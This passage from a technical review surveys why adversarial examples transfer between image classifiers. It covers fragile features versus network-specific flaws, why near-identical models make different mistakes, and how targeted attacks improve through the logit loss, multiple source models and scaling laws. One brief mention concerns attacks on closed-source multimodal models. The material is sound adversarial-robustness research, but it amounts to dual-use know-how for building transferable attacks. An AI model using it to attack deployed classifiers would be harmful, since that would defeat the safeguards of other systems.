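Crawford and colleagues tried to count the two kinds. They trained four more networks with the source model's architecture and training procedure but different random seeds, and averaged the four networks' predicted probabilities. They then measured how far an attack moved this average, using the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions:

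JS_Δ = distance between the average prediction on x and on x′ ÷ typical distance between unaltered images of classes y and t

A value of 1 means that, for the four networks, the altered cat differs from the original as much as a real dog differs from a real cat. A value near 0 means that the perturbation has hardly affected the four networks. Crawford and colleagues call examples with values near 0 "adversarial bugs" and treat them as flaws of one network.

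They attacked a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 with 100 steps of targeted PGD and counted only examples that changed its prediction. The table gives the share of these examples with JS_Δ below 0.10. The last column is for a network trained with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which favours parameters whose loss stays low when the parameters change slightly.

| Largest change to a colour value (of 255 steps) | Ordinary training | SAM |
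|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64.3% | 27.8% |
| 3 | 39.6% | 16.2% |
| 5 | 14.5% | 3.8% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 0.2% |

At the smallest perturbation size, most successful attacks exploited flaws specific to one network, but at 8 steps almost none did. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the share of successful attacks that exploited such flaws in an ordinarily trained network fell more slowly, from 34.7% at 3 steps to 10.3% at 8 and 1.2% at 16. Exploiting a flaw apparently takes a smaller change to the image than adding a feature does, but when the limit on the change is large enough, the gradient mostly leads to features.

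This fits Waseda and colleagues' finding that the smallest perturbations hardly transfer. It also fits Liu and colleagues' map of VGG-16, which shows a small, enclosed region of errors. At the 16 steps that current benchmarks allow, flaws specific to a single network should be rare, at least if ImageNet resembles these smaller datasets.

However, the measure is circular as evidence that features cause transfer, because it defines feature use by the effect on other networks. Two further tests give it some independent support. In the relabelling experiment above, a new network learned nothing from examples that don't transfer. The second test applied the small random flips, crops, rotations and colour changes used in the network's training. A real pattern of class t should survive a slight rotation, for example. After these changes, the source still gave the wrong class t to 95.1% of ordinary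 adversarial examples, but to only 3.9% of those designed not to transfer. It returned to the correct class on 85.7% of the latter.

Crawford and colleagues also plotted the loss around individual examples. Around an example that relied on features, the loss curved about as gently as around an ordinary photograph. Around one that didn't, the low-loss region for class t was a narrow pit, so a small random change to the image could undo the attack. SAM sharply reduced the share of flaws at small sizes, but the average perturbation needed to insert features had a Euclidean size of 0.38 with or without it. This also suggests that the two kinds of example come from different weaknesses, since otherwise a method that helped against one should have helped against the other.

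The measure has two limitations when applied to same mistakes. The four networks shared the source's architecture, so a transformer may not use the patterns they all use. JS_Δ also rises whenever the average prediction moves away from the true class, even if it moves to a class other than t. For example, if the source labels an altered cat image "dog" and the other four networks label it "frog", the image would count as relying on features. Telling whether the networks make the same mistake as the source would require recording how often they output t.

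### Do the features survive a change of training objective?

All of these experiments used networks that learned from labels. Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, argued that a pattern useful only for that purpose is a shortcut, not a real feature. A meaningless mark added to every training photograph of a dog would also help a classifier recognise those dogs. They proposed that a real feature should be useful under other training objectives too, and tested three that don't use labels:

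- Contrastive learning trains a network to give similar internal representations to two altered versions of the same image.
- Masked image modelling trains it to fill in hidden patches.
- Diffusion training teaches it to remove noise.

The training images Li and colleagues used came from another method by Ilyas and colleagues. It alters one photograph until a standard network's internal activations match those for a second photograph, then gives it the second photograph's label. The result still looks like the first photograph. An ordinary classifier that Ilyas and colleagues trained on such images reached 87.7% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues trained a network on them under each objective, added a simple linear classifier that did use the labels, and divided its accuracy by the accuracy the same objective achieves on ordinary photographs.

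On CIFAR-10, the lowest value of this ratio across training objectives was 0.31. When the images were built with a robust model instead, the lowest was 0.79. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the images with non-robust features gave a ratio of 0.65 when the network learned from labels and 0.14 when it was trained with diffusion.

A less damaging explanation for these low ratios is that the test may measure how prominent a pattern is, and a faint pattern can still belong to real dogs. A network that learns without labels has to represent whatever is most prominent in the image, which here is the first photograph, and that photograph has nothing to do with the label. A faint pattern helps very little with filling in patches or removing noise. The images built with a robust model visibly resemble the class on their label, which gives them a large advantage.

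Li and colleagues' transfer test, which is harder to dismiss, found that the training objective affected transfer more than the architecture did. Adversarial examples transferred well between a ResNet-50, a DenseNet-121 and an Inception-V3 that had all learned from labels, but poorly between networks with different training objectives, even when both were ResNet-50s.

This limits the feature account without refuting it. Models seem to share fragile features when they learn the same task in the same way, as most of the models compared so far in this report did. The agreement share would probably be lower between a network trained on labels and one trained to fill in patches. Li and colleagues measured only accuracy after the attack, so their results don't show whether the few examples that transferred produced the same mistake.

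### Do people lean towards the same wrong class?

If perturbations contain real patterns of the wrong class, people might respond to them slightly too, even though people share neither architecture nor training data with the models. In 2018, Elsayed and colleagues perturbed images to fool a group of networks, then showed them to people for less than a tenth of a second. In one test, people had to choose between two wrong classes, and they tended to pick the one the perturbation aimed at. In 2023, Veerabadran and colleagues showed people two perturbed versions of a photograph side by side, with no time limit, and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat. People picked the version perturbed towards "cat" more often than chance, even when each colour value had changed by at most 2 on a scale of 0 to 255. People still recognised what the photographs showed, and the effect was small, but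 it is hard to explain if perturbations exploit only the flaws of particular networks. It suggests that people can faintly perceive some of the patterns.

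## Why do nearly identical models still make different mistakes?

Two networks with the same architecture and starting weights, trained on the same images, still give different wrong answers to some adversarial examples. Waseda and colleagues attribute this to the fragile features described in the previous section. A perturbation can contain patterns of several wrong classes, and two models may rely on those patterns to different degrees. The researchers showed that such perturbations exist by deliberately building them. It is still unknown whether different mistakes under ordinary attacks arise in the same way.

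### Near-copies that disagree

On STL-10, Waseda and colleagues attacked a source model with one-step targeted examples, then tested those examples on a second network with the same architecture and starting weights. The second network made a different mistake on about 20% of the examples that fooled the source. A network and its own earlier checkpoints also made different mistakes, and maps of their decision boundaries show areas where versions only 20 training passes apart do so.

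Two networks with the same starting weights can still end up different, because training presents the images in random order and, in some networks, switches off random units (dropout). In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) measured how small a difference is enough to separate two runs. They trained a network for a while, copied it, slightly altered the weights of one copy, and finished training both with identical image order and no other randomness. Early in training, changing a single weight reliably led the copies to separate solutions, meaning that networks with weights partway between the two had a higher loss. The same change later in training had no such effect. They didn't test the copies on adversarial examples, but their result makes it unsurprising that two runs from the same start end up using fragile patterns differently.

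The checkpoints need another explanation, because they belong to a single run and the later ones come well after the unstable early period. The weight that the network gives to each pattern may change between checkpoints, but the kind of feature it uses probably doesn't change much. *Going Further* (2023) used CIFAR-10 to test the idea that networks learn robust features first and non-robust ones afterwards. Examples made on a half-trained network transferred better than a fully trained network's to targets that use robust features, as expected, but they also transferred better to targets that use non-robust features, where they should have done worse if the idea were right.

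### Two features with different weights

When Waseda and colleagues gradually raised the perturbation size ε on CIFAR-10, the same mistake ratio rose, but the different mistake ratio stayed constant or rose too. This suggests that different mistakes don't arise only because a small perturbation leaves an image where several classes meet, so that tiny differences between models decide the answer. If they did, a stronger perturbation should bring the models into agreement.

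The feature hypothesis explains why a stronger perturbation doesn't necessarily help. Suppose a perturbation adds 1.0 unit of dog feature and 0.9 units of frog feature to a picture of a cat. Model A multiplies dog features by 1.0 and frog features by 0.8, while model B multiplies them by 0.7 and 1.0. Both models give "cat" a score of 0.5, which we keep fixed for simplicity.

| Dog and frog features added | Model A's scores (dog, frog) | Model B's scores (dog, frog) | Outcome |
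|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 and 0.9 | 1.00, 0.72 | 0.70, 0.90 | A outputs "dog", B outputs "frog" |
| 2.0 and 1.8 | 2.00, 1.44 | 1.40, 1.80 | A outputs "dog", B outputs "frog" |
| 1.0 and 0.5 | 1.00, 0.40 | 0.70, 0.50 | Both output "dog" |

Doubling the perturbation changes neither model's answer, but removing some of the frog feature makes them agree, because the answers depend on the ratio of frog feature to dog feature. Model A scores "dog" above "frog" when this ratio is below 1.0/0.8 = 1.25, and model B does so when it is below 0.7/1.0 = 0.7. Between 0.7 and 1.25, a perturbation large enough to fool both models makes A answer "dog" and B answer "frog". This range narrows as the models become more alike, but it disappears only if they weight the two features in exactly the same proportion. Near-copies should therefore still disagree sometimes, but less often than unrelated models.

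The example fits one part of the data less well. If a larger ε only scaled up the same mix of features, the newly fooled examples would split between same and different mistakes in about the same proportion as the earlier ones, and both ratios would rise. But sometimes only the same mistake ratio rose. A repeated attack could cause this by changing the mix. As the source becomes more confident in "dog", the "dog" term dominates the gradient, so later steps add mostly dog features and the mix moves towards the range where both models output "dog". This can't be the whole explanation, because a one-step attack has no later steps.

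Real networks are also nonlinear, and making a perturbation larger can change the label. In *Multi-attacks*, Fort (2023) built a perturbation that gave a picture of an airplane a different chosen label at one, two, three, four and five times its original strength. Another perturbation made a network label a picture of a bird "nematode" at every strength from 1 to about 160. Fort searched for both perturbations deliberately, so they show what can happen in a network, not what usually happens.

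### Steering two models to different classes

To check whether one image can hold features of two wrong classes, Waseda and colleagues first made images that two models misclassify differently. For each training image they picked two classes at random, t₁ for the first model and t₂ for the second, and added the two losses together:

minimise L(F₁(x′), t₁) + L(F₂(x′), t₂) subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

The attack ran for 100 steps with full access to both models. On CIFAR-10 and STL-10, over 90% of the images made each model predict its own target class. On Fashion-MNIST, the rate was 60% for a pair made up of a convolutional and a fully connected network. The fully connected network was harder to steer, and two fully connected networks with the same starting weights reached only 46%.

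Kwon, Kim and colleagues, in *Multi-Targeted Adversarial Example in Evasion Attack on Deep Neural Network*, had already reported 100% success at using one image to make several MNIST models predict different target classes. Khan, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Do Deep Minds Think Alike?*, trained digit classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. They took four of these classifiers and 25 images of the digit 0, and tried all 15 ways of choosing which classifiers to attack. Every time, one of their two methods found an image that made the attacked networks predict randomly chosen classes while the others stayed correct. They concluded that nominally equivalent networks "do not in fact 'think alike' at all".

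That conclusion is too strong, because an attacker can easily steer two models to different mistakes even when the models are much alike. In Fort's experiment on a single ResNet-50, one perturbation added to about 160 different pictures made the network assign each picture its own randomly chosen ImageNet class, with 100% success. Such perturbations were larger than usual, but each had to satisfy about 160 conditions at once, while steering two models involves only two.

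Fort's rough model of this freedom supposes that N small regions surround each image, each belonging to one of C classes at random. Meeting n demands by luck then requires

N · (1/C)ⁿ ≥ 1

For 100 pictures and 1,000 classes, N must be at least 10³⁰⁰. Two unrelated ten-class models would need only 100 regions. Nearly identical models are related, so they would need more, but 10³⁰⁰ leaves a large margin.

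The success rates are also a poor measure of how similar two models are. On CIFAR-10, steering worked 95.4% of the time for a ResNet-18 and a VGG-16, 92.0% for two ResNet-18s with the same starting weights, and 99.2% for two VGG-16s with the same starting weights. It worked more often for the two VGG-16s than for the VGG and the ResNet, even though the VGG-16s shared both an architecture and starting weights. The steering does show that even near-copies respond differently somewhere within the permitted distance of nearly every image, but it doesn't show how often an attack not designed to find such places reaches one.

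### Training new networks on the steered images

An attacker with full access to the models could have steered them by exploiting flaws in each, without adding any real features. To check for this, Waseda and colleagues ran the relabelling test of Ilyas and colleagues on the steered images twice, once labelling them with the first model's class, t₁, and once with the second model's class, t₂.

The table uses data from the supplement to Waseda and colleagues' paper. Each accuracy cell gives the result for a new ResNet-18, then for a new VGG-16. Pairs of the same architecture also shared their starting weights. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy.

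| Dataset | Steered models | Steering success | Accuracy after training on t₁ | Accuracy after training on t₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 95.4% | 51.3%, 53.9% | 10.2%, 71.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two ResNet-18s | 92.0% | 50.1%, 54.1% | 59.2%, 58.9% |
| CIFAR-10 | Two VGG-16s | 99.2% | 63.5%, 68.8% | 11.0%, 73.1% |
| STL-10 | ResNet-18 and VGG-16 | 99.0% | 24.0%, 25.4% | 53.7%, 57.2% |
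| STL-10 | Two ResNet-18s | 99.0% | 18.6%, 20.1% | 32.5%, 32.4% |
| STL-10 | Two VGG-16s | 99.2% | 38.5%, 51.8% | 52.2%, 52.2% |

On Fashion-MNIST, new networks reached between 62% and 83% accuracy, whichever of the two sets of labels they trained on. So in most cases, a network could learn to recognise real photographs from the same images with either set of labels, even though the two sets were unrelated. This is good evidence that one perturbation can contain useful features of two wrong classes.

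Two of the CIFAR-10 results don't fit the pattern: a ResNet-18 trained on t₂ scored only 10.2% and 11.0%, figures the paper gives only in its supplement. Waseda and colleagues describe the accuracies as above chance for all pairs, but on 10,000 test images a network guessing at random would often score 10.2%. The 11.0% is slightly higher than guessing would usually produce, but still too low for the network to be useful as a classifier. Both figures come from the best training settings found in a search.

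The features were nevertheless in the images, because a VGG-16 learned from the same images and labels and reached 71.0% and 73.1%, the two highest accuracies in the table. A ResNet-18 can also sometimes learn features that fool a VGG-16. With the two steered VGG-16s, it scored 63.5% on t₁ and 11.0% on t₂, although those two VGG-16s had the same architecture and starting weights and were attacked in the same way. The ResNet-18 may have memorised the images in the failed runs, as large networks can do even with random labels. Whatever the reason, the results weaken the claim that any network can learn both sets of features, but not the claim that both sets can be present.

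### A linear proof with two classes

Waseda and colleagues also prove that two accurate models can respond very differently to the same perturbation if they weight weak features differently. The true class y is +1 or −1, and there are d features, each equal to ηy plus random noise with a standard deviation of 1. Since η is small, a single feature says very little about the class. Model A gives feature i a weight proportional to i, so it relies mostly on the last features. Model B uses the same weights in reverse order:

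score of A = Σ i · xᵢ

score of B = Σ (d + 1 − i) · xᵢ

Each model predicts the sign of its score. On average A's score is ηy · d(d + 1)/2, with a standard deviation of √(d(d + 1)(2d + 1)/6). The proof sets

η = √(6(2d + 1) / (d(d + 1)))

or about 0.11 for 1,000 features. The average score is then exactly 3 standard deviations on the correct side of the boundary, and the same holds for B. Both models are right more than 99% of the time.

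The attacker now shifts the first half of the features by 2η towards the wrong class, changing their average from ηy to −ηy. These features carry about a quarter of A's total weight, so A's margin falls from 3 standard deviations to 1.5, and A is still right about 93% of the time. They carry about three-quarters of B's weight, so B's margin falls to −1.5 and its accuracy to about 7%.

The proof uses only two classes, though, so whenever both models are wrong, they give the same wrong class. It shows that an example can fool one model but not another. Waseda and colleagues say that a simple extension to more classes would allow different mistakes, and the cat example above is in effect such an extension, but neither their statement nor the example establishes how often different mistakes occur.

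The proof also picks its perturbation by hand, but standard attacks can be worked out for the same two models. The one-step sign attack with ε = 2η shifts every feature and makes the same perturbation for A and B, because all the weights are positive. It moves both margins from 3 to −3, so it transfers almost perfectly. An attack on B with a Euclidean limit changes the features in proportion to B's weights. These have a cosine of about 0.5 with A's weights, so the attack moves A's score about half as far as B's. If it takes B's margin from 3 to −1, A's drops only to 1. Doubling the perturbation takes the margins to −5 and −1, and both models are usually wrong. A larger perturbation thus removes the difference between these two models, whereas different mistakes on CIFAR-10 persisted at every perturbation size.

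### Other ways to a different mistake

All the steered images came from an attack designed to make the models' predictions differ, and Waseda and colleagues didn't run the relabelling test on different mistakes that arose without such an attack. They don't attribute all mistakes to non-robust features, and they leave the search for other mechanisms to future work.

Their closest evidence from an ordinary attack is that the agreement share rose when they added DenseNet-121 to the attack on CIFAR-10. Their hypothesis predicts this, because an attack on two networks should favour features that both use. But such an attack is also less able to exploit a flaw that only one of them has, so the result fits other explanations equally well.

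Even networks that differ only in their random seeds commonly have flaws they don't share. Nakkiran designed adversarial examples that would not transfer between models. They fooled one ResNet-18 98.6% of the time, but made a newly trained ResNet-18 predict the chosen class only 0.8% of the time. Examples made with ordinary PGD did so 52.1% of the time.

Two models can make different mistakes when a perturbation exploits both a feature they share and a flaw that only one of them has. The flaw alone would fool only the model that has it. Suppose both models multiply frog features by 1.0 and give the correct answer, "cat", a score of 0.5. The perturbation adds 0.9 units of frog feature, which raises both models' scores for "frog" to 0.9. It also exploits a flaw that raises only the source's score for "dog", to 1.0. The source then outputs "dog" and the target outputs "frog", although both use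 the frog feature in exactly the same way.

A single feature might also lead two models to different mistakes if several classes share it. On the aircraft photographs, the two models' wrong answers tended to be aircraft from the same manufacturer. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the target model mistook features of one class for those of a similar class. A perturbation containing a pattern common to many Boeings could lead two models to predict different Boeings, without containing separate features for each.

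A fourth possible reason is the way networks store features. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) studies networks that represent more features than they have dimensions. The features can't all be at right angles to each other, so pushing the network towards one class also changes the scores of others. In a vision transformer, an attack that turned a truck into a car also raised the score for "ship" and lowered the score for "horse". If another network arranges these classes slightly differently, the same attack might make "ship" score higher than "car".

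How similarly two networks arrange their features depends on the training data. In small artificial networks, Stevinson and colleagues found that only 5% of attacks transferred between random seeds when the inputs were uncorrelated and each seed produced its own arrangement. When correlations in the data forced nearly the same arrangement on every seed, 98% transferred. Vision transformers trained on CIFAR-10 were closer to the second case. The pattern of overlap between their classes had a correlation of 0.80 to 0.99 across seeds, depending on how many dimensions the network had to represent them, which is similar enough for the models to agree often but not always. Stevinson and colleagues measured whether attacks succeeded, not which wrong class the second network gave, and they present interference between features as one sufficient cause of adversarial examples among others. Interference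 could also explain why two models weight the same features differently, so it is compatible with the hypothesis of Waseda and colleagues.

An experimenter could test whether flaws or differently weighted features explain ordinary cases where two models make different mistakes. Crawford and colleagues found that small rotations, crops and colour changes usually undid an attack that relied on a flaw, but not one that relied on features. If the source outputs "dog" because of a flaw and the target outputs "frog" because of a feature, a slight rotation should often change the source's answer to "frog" and leave the target's unchanged. If both answers rely on features, both should stay the same.

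## Why does a wrong class chosen by the attacker transfer less often?

When a non-targeted attack fools two models, they often give the same wrong class, although the attacker didn't aim for it. But in early tests on ImageNet, a wrong class that the attacker chose almost never transferred. A chosen class is usually much farther from the image than the class a non-targeted attack ends up in, and the early attacks reached it mainly through patterns that affected only the source model. Newer attacks make more use of patterns that models share, and the best of them now get most ordinary image classifiers to output the chosen class.

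### The early results

Liu and colleagues gave each of 100 images a chosen class far in meaning from the true one, such as "window screen" for a viaduct. Iterated attacks on one network made that network output the chosen class every time. The other four networks output it for only 0% to 4% of the images, although non-targeted examples of similar size fooled them 61% to 95% of the time. Larger perturbations didn't help. When Liu and colleagues accepted the chosen class anywhere in a network's top five, the highest rate was still only 10%. *Adversarial Attacks and Defences Competition* (2018) reports that one team's targeted examples in a 2017 contest lowered other models' accuracy but produced the chosen class close to 0% of the time.

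Some of this gap comes from the scoring, since any of 999 wrong classes counts as a non-targeted success and only one counts as a targeted success. A fairer comparison counts how often the other networks predict the same wrong class as VGG-16 under each kind of attack. Non-targeted examples made on VGG-16 led each of the other networks to VGG-16's wrong class on 15 to 19 of the 100 images. Targeted examples made on VGG-16 did so on 1 or 2 images. A wrong class determined by VGG-16's gradient was therefore about ten times as likely to transfer as one chosen by the attacker.

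Liu and colleagues offered a partial reason. In their two-dimensional slice around the anemone fish image, each network gave at most 21 of the 1,000 labels, so an attacker restricted to that slice could not have reached the rest. A one-step attack is even more restricted because it moves along a single line. Most one-step targeted attacks failed even on the source network, however large the perturbation.

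The shortage of labels can't explain why the iterated attacks failed to transfer. Those attacks aren't confined to the line, and they reached the chosen class on the source every time. A more informative slice points from the same photograph towards an example that Liu and colleagues had made on four networks at once. The areas in which those four networks output the chosen class nearly coincided. The fifth network, ResNet-101, had a much smaller area with almost the same centre. At least for this image, the chosen class lay in the same direction for all five networks, and an attack made without ResNet-101 could easily miss its area.

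### Distance to the chosen class

A non-targeted attack usually ends up in a wrong class near the image, while a class picked at random from 1,000 typically ranks around 500th for that image. *Feature Space Targeted Attacks by Statistic Alignment* (2021) points out that it is easier to make a model mistake a cat for a dog than for an airplane.

If the attacker chooses a class that the target model considers unlikely, the attack can fool the model into outputting a different wrong class. Suppose, as an invented example, that the target model scores a picture of a cat 5 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 0 for "airplane". A perturbation made on another model lowers the target model's score for "cat" by 2 and raises its score for the chosen class by 3. If the attacker chose "dog", the scores become 3 for "cat" and 7 for "dog", and the attack succeeds. If the attacker chose "airplane", the scores become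 3 for "cat", 4 for "dog" and 3 for "airplane", so the model is still fooled but outputs "dog" instead of "airplane".

*On Success and Simplicity* (Zhao, Liu and Larson, 2020) used ImageNet to measure the effect of distance, choosing classes by their rank on the original image. The table gives the share of examples for which the target model output the chosen class. The first attack minimises the usual loss, which is the negative logarithm of the chosen class's probability. The second raises the chosen class's raw score, or logit.

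| Rank of the chosen class on the original image | Usual loss | Logit loss |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd | 89.9% | 83.8% |
| 10th | 76.7% | 81.3% |
| 200th | 49.7% | 75.0% |
| 500th | 43.1% | 71.0% |
| 800th | 37.0% | 65.1% |
| 1,000th | 25.1% | 52.8% |

With the usual loss, the least likely class transferred less than a third as often as the runner-up. This is strong evidence that distance matters, because only the choice of class changed down each column. But with the logit loss, the least likely class still transferred more than half the time, so a better attack can largely overcome the effect of distance. A weaker form of the pattern appears in models that describe images in words. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (2026) found that the image pairs in successful targeted attacks were slightly more similar on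 all 12 models tested, though it doesn't treat the similarity as the cause.

### Attacks that stopped too soon

The logit loss helps with distant classes because the usual loss fades as the attack succeeds on the source. If p is the probability that the source gives to the chosen class and z is that class's score, then

slope of the usual loss with respect to z = p − 1

slope of the logit loss with respect to z = −1

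Once the source model gives the chosen class a probability of 99%, the usual loss has a gradient on that class's score only a hundredth as large as the logit loss's. The target model may still give the class a low score at that point, but the attack has almost stopped improving it. The smaller gradient may not be the whole reason, because these attacks use only the gradient's sign at each step. The two losses also push in different directions, since the usual loss uses part of each step to lower the wrong classes that still compete with the chosen one in the source, and these may not be the ones that compete in the target.

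Some of the early pessimism about chosen classes also came from researchers stopping their attacks too soon, typically after 20 steps or fewer. That is enough for non-targeted attacks, which converge quickly, but not for targeted ones. When Zhao and colleagues used the logit loss to make examples on ResNet-50, DenseNet-121 output the chosen class for 29.3% of them after 20 steps and 72.5% after 300. With the usual loss, the same increase in steps raised the rate only from 26.9% to 42.6%.

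Running more steps doesn't help with every source model, however. After 300 steps on VGG-16, adversarial examples made with the logit loss still got DenseNet-121 to predict the chosen class only 13.2% of the time. Zhao and colleagues suggest that ResNet and DenseNet are better sources because of their skip connections, which pass a layer's input around it unchanged.

### Different parts of the image

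Two models may also depend on different parts of the image for evidence of the chosen class. *Everywhere Attack* (Zeng, Cui and colleagues, 2025) uses heat maps to show which parts of an image most affect a network's score for a class. Earlier work had found that for the true class these regions tend to overlap across networks. For a chosen class they often don't, perhaps because the image contains no real object of that class to fix the location. In one example, an attack on VGG-16 aimed to have a photograph of someone wearing a flower crown classified as a "marmoset", a small monkey. VGG-16's score for "marmoset" depended mostly on the lower part of the crown, but ResNet-50's depended mostly on the lower right of the image, and the attack failed to transfer.

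On average over 200 images, the source's region covered only 25% to 38% of the target's. Zeng and colleagues therefore attacked many blocks of the image separately as well as the whole, so that each block would contain some evidence for the chosen class. Coverage rose to between 50% and 65%, and the attacks transferred more often. With the usual loss and VGG-16 as the source, average success across four targets rose from 0.2% to 10.2%. For the strongest attack they tested, with ResNet-50 as the source, it rose from 60.9% to 69.8%.

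This supports their explanation better than the heat maps alone, because they changed the coverage and success changed with it. But the new attack also combines gradients from ten versions of the image at every step, which could improve transfer by making the perturbation less specific to the source model, even if location didn't matter. The modest results from VGG-16 also suggest that misplaced evidence is only one obstacle to transfer.

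### Making examples on several models

An attacker can discourage patterns that only one model uses by minimising the average loss over several source models. A simple calculation shows why this should work. Suppose every model's gradient has length 1 and consists of a part that all models share and a private part unrelated to anyone else's. If c is the cosine between any two models' gradients, the average of T gradients has this cosine with the gradient of a model outside the group:

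c / √(c + (1 − c)/T)

When the gradients of several source models are added, the parts specific to each model partly cancel, while the shared parts reinforce each other. If the gradients of any two models have a cosine of 0.02, similar to what Liu and colleagues measured on ImageNet, the cosine between the summed gradient and the target model's gradient is 0.02 for one source, 0.04 for four and 0.11 for 64.

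When Liu and colleagues attacked four networks together, the fifth network assigned the attacker's chosen class to between 11% (GoogLeNet) and 46% (ResNet-50) of the images, depending on which network was left out. When they attacked only one network, the range was 0% to 4%. The four-network perturbations were also larger, with a typical change of about 30 colour steps rather than 23, but enlarging the single-network perturbations had made no difference, so most of the improvement must have come from the additional networks. Non-targeted examples still transferred more often. Those made on four networks fooled the fifth at least 94% of the time, with a typical change of only about 17 steps.

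Zhao and colleagues later compared attacks that used one ResNet as the source with attacks that used four, for ten chosen classes and with the logit loss. When each colour value could change by at most 16 steps, the additional sources raised success on DenseNet-121 from 75.9% to 99.4%. The gain was larger at a limit of 8 steps, where success rose from 44.5% to 92.6%.

A different team, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks*, increased the number of ImageNet sources to 64, with a limit of 8 steps and five chosen classes. They found that success on networks outside the group followed

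success rate = α · log T + C

where α and C depend on the target model and the chosen class. Each doubling of the number of sources adds about the same number of percentage points, so going from 32 to 64 networks helps no more than going from one to two. The formula must break down eventually, since success can't exceed 100%. In the same study, non-targeted attacks needed a limit of just 2 steps, because at larger limits their success easily reached 100% and the trend disappeared. A chosen class evidently still takes a bigger change to the image.

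They also found that plain averaging can stall the attack. With up to 30 sources, the networks' gradients increasingly cancelled each other until their average was close to zero. The calculation above predicts some of this cancellation, since with c = 0.02 the average of 64 gradients is only 19% as long as a single one. The scaling law held only for attacks that counteract the cancellation, for example by favouring directions on which the gradients agree.

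As the number of sources grew, the perturbations looked more and more like the chosen class. Zhao and colleagues had seen something similar when they removed the limit on perturbation size. They argued that transferring a chosen class depends on features that people can also understand, while non-targeted transfer needs only fragile features. This probably overstates the difference, at least for similar networks. Nakkiran's ordinary attacks transferred the chosen class from one ResNet-18 to another about half the time, and the relabelling experiments found useful patterns of a chosen class in perturbations that look like noise to people. Visible features may matter more when the architectures are very different.

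If the perturbation shows the chosen class clearly enough, a model that outputs that class isn't making much of a mistake. *Concept-based Adversarial Attack* (2025) observes that the methods with the highest transfer typically add strong visual features of the chosen class. *Scaling Laws for Black-box Adversarial Attacks* compares its own attack, at perturbation limits of 16 steps or more, to generating a new image. High success rates at that size therefore partly measure how well an attacker can draw a faint image of the chosen class.

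### From ResNet-18 to VGG-16

In the CIFAR-10 test by Waseda and colleagues, adding DenseNet-121 to the targeted attack on ResNet-18 raised the agreement share with VGG-16 from 63% to 80%. Both attacks used the same 5,000 images and the same chosen classes, so their results can also be compared over all the images.

Waseda and colleagues had predicted that different mistakes would become rarer. Whether they did depends on the denominator:

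| Share of | Same mistakes, one source | Same mistakes, two sources | Different mistakes, one source | Different mistakes, two sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 5,000 images | 8.5% | 16.8% | 5.0% | 4.3% |
| Examples that fooled ResNet-18 | 9.3% | 28.0% | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Examples that fooled both models | 63% | 80% | 37% | 20% |

Same mistakes increased on every measure. Their number nearly doubled on identical images, so a change in which examples passed the filter can't explain the increase. The number of different mistakes fell only because the joint attack fooled ResNet-18 on fewer images. Their share of the examples that fooled ResNet-18 rose from 5.5%. If it had stayed the same, there would have been about 164 different mistakes instead of 216.

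The prediction therefore holds for the kind of error VGG-16 makes once it is fooled, but not for the chance that an example that fools ResNet-18 causes a different mistake. The first row is the relevant one for an attacker who cares about the chosen class, and it shows a clear but moderate gain from the second source. That row is approximate because Waseda and colleagues counted matches with whatever wrong class ResNet-18 gave, which wasn't necessarily the one the attacker chose.

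### Has the gap narrowed?

In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran five attacks in both non-targeted and targeted form on the same images, so the two forms can be compared directly. They used ResNet-50 as the source and a limit of 16 steps. All five attacks transform the image in random or learned ways while computing the gradient, which makes the perturbation depend less on the source's details. The table shows the average results over seven ordinary networks, four of them vision transformers.

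| Attack | Any wrong class (non-targeted) | Chosen class (targeted) |
|---|---|---|
| L2T | 85.5% | 77.6% |
| BSR | 84.5% | 27.0% |
| DeCoWA | 81.8% | 25.9% |
| OPS | 96.5% | 23.7% |
| STM | 79.3% | 15.1% |

For L2T, which learns the best combination of transformations as it goes, the gap has shrunk to 8 points. On one transformer, Visformer, the targeted version did better, at 93.6% against 88.0%. This can happen because the targeted attacks ran for 300 steps and the non-targeted ones for 10, so the comparison is biased toward the targeted attacks. The gap between the best attack of each kind is 19 points. For the other four attacks, the gap is still more than 50 points, and the attack with the highest non-targeted success rate had one of the lowest targeted success rates.

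L2T's result also sets a minimum for the share of errors on which two networks agree. Its targeted examples made ResNet-50 output the chosen class every time, so whenever another network output that class, the two made the same mistake. Since a network can't be fooled on more than 100% of the images, at least 77.6% of its errors must have matched ResNet-50's, on average. In Liu and colleagues' non-targeted test, the share for VGG-16 and the networks it was used to attack was 17% to 23%. The networks and attacks differ too much for an exact comparison, but a sustained targeted attack can apparently produce more agreement than a non-targeted one.

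Other recent methods fall between these extremes. In the benchmark, the attack of Zeng and colleagues averaged 54% on the same seven networks, and a method called M3D averaged 62%. M3D trains a generator of perturbations against two networks and penalises disagreement between them. *Minimizing Maximum Model Discrepancy for Transferable Black-box Targeted Attacks* (2022), which introduced M3D, found that it produced the chosen class far more often than an older generator, even though the two fooled the target model about equally often.

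Success rates still vary widely with the set-up. When the logit attack used ResNet-50 as its source, VGG-16 predicted the chosen class 62.7% of the time in Zhao and colleagues' test and 22.8% of the time in the benchmark. The source model's weights may be one reason, since Wang and colleagues recommend newer ResNet weights trained with stronger image augmentation. Adding source models doesn't guarantee success. A basic attack using four convolutional networks as sources fooled the four transformers 54% of the time on average, but its targeted version produced the chosen class less than 1% of the time. L2T reached 74% on the same transformers with ResNet-50 as its only source.

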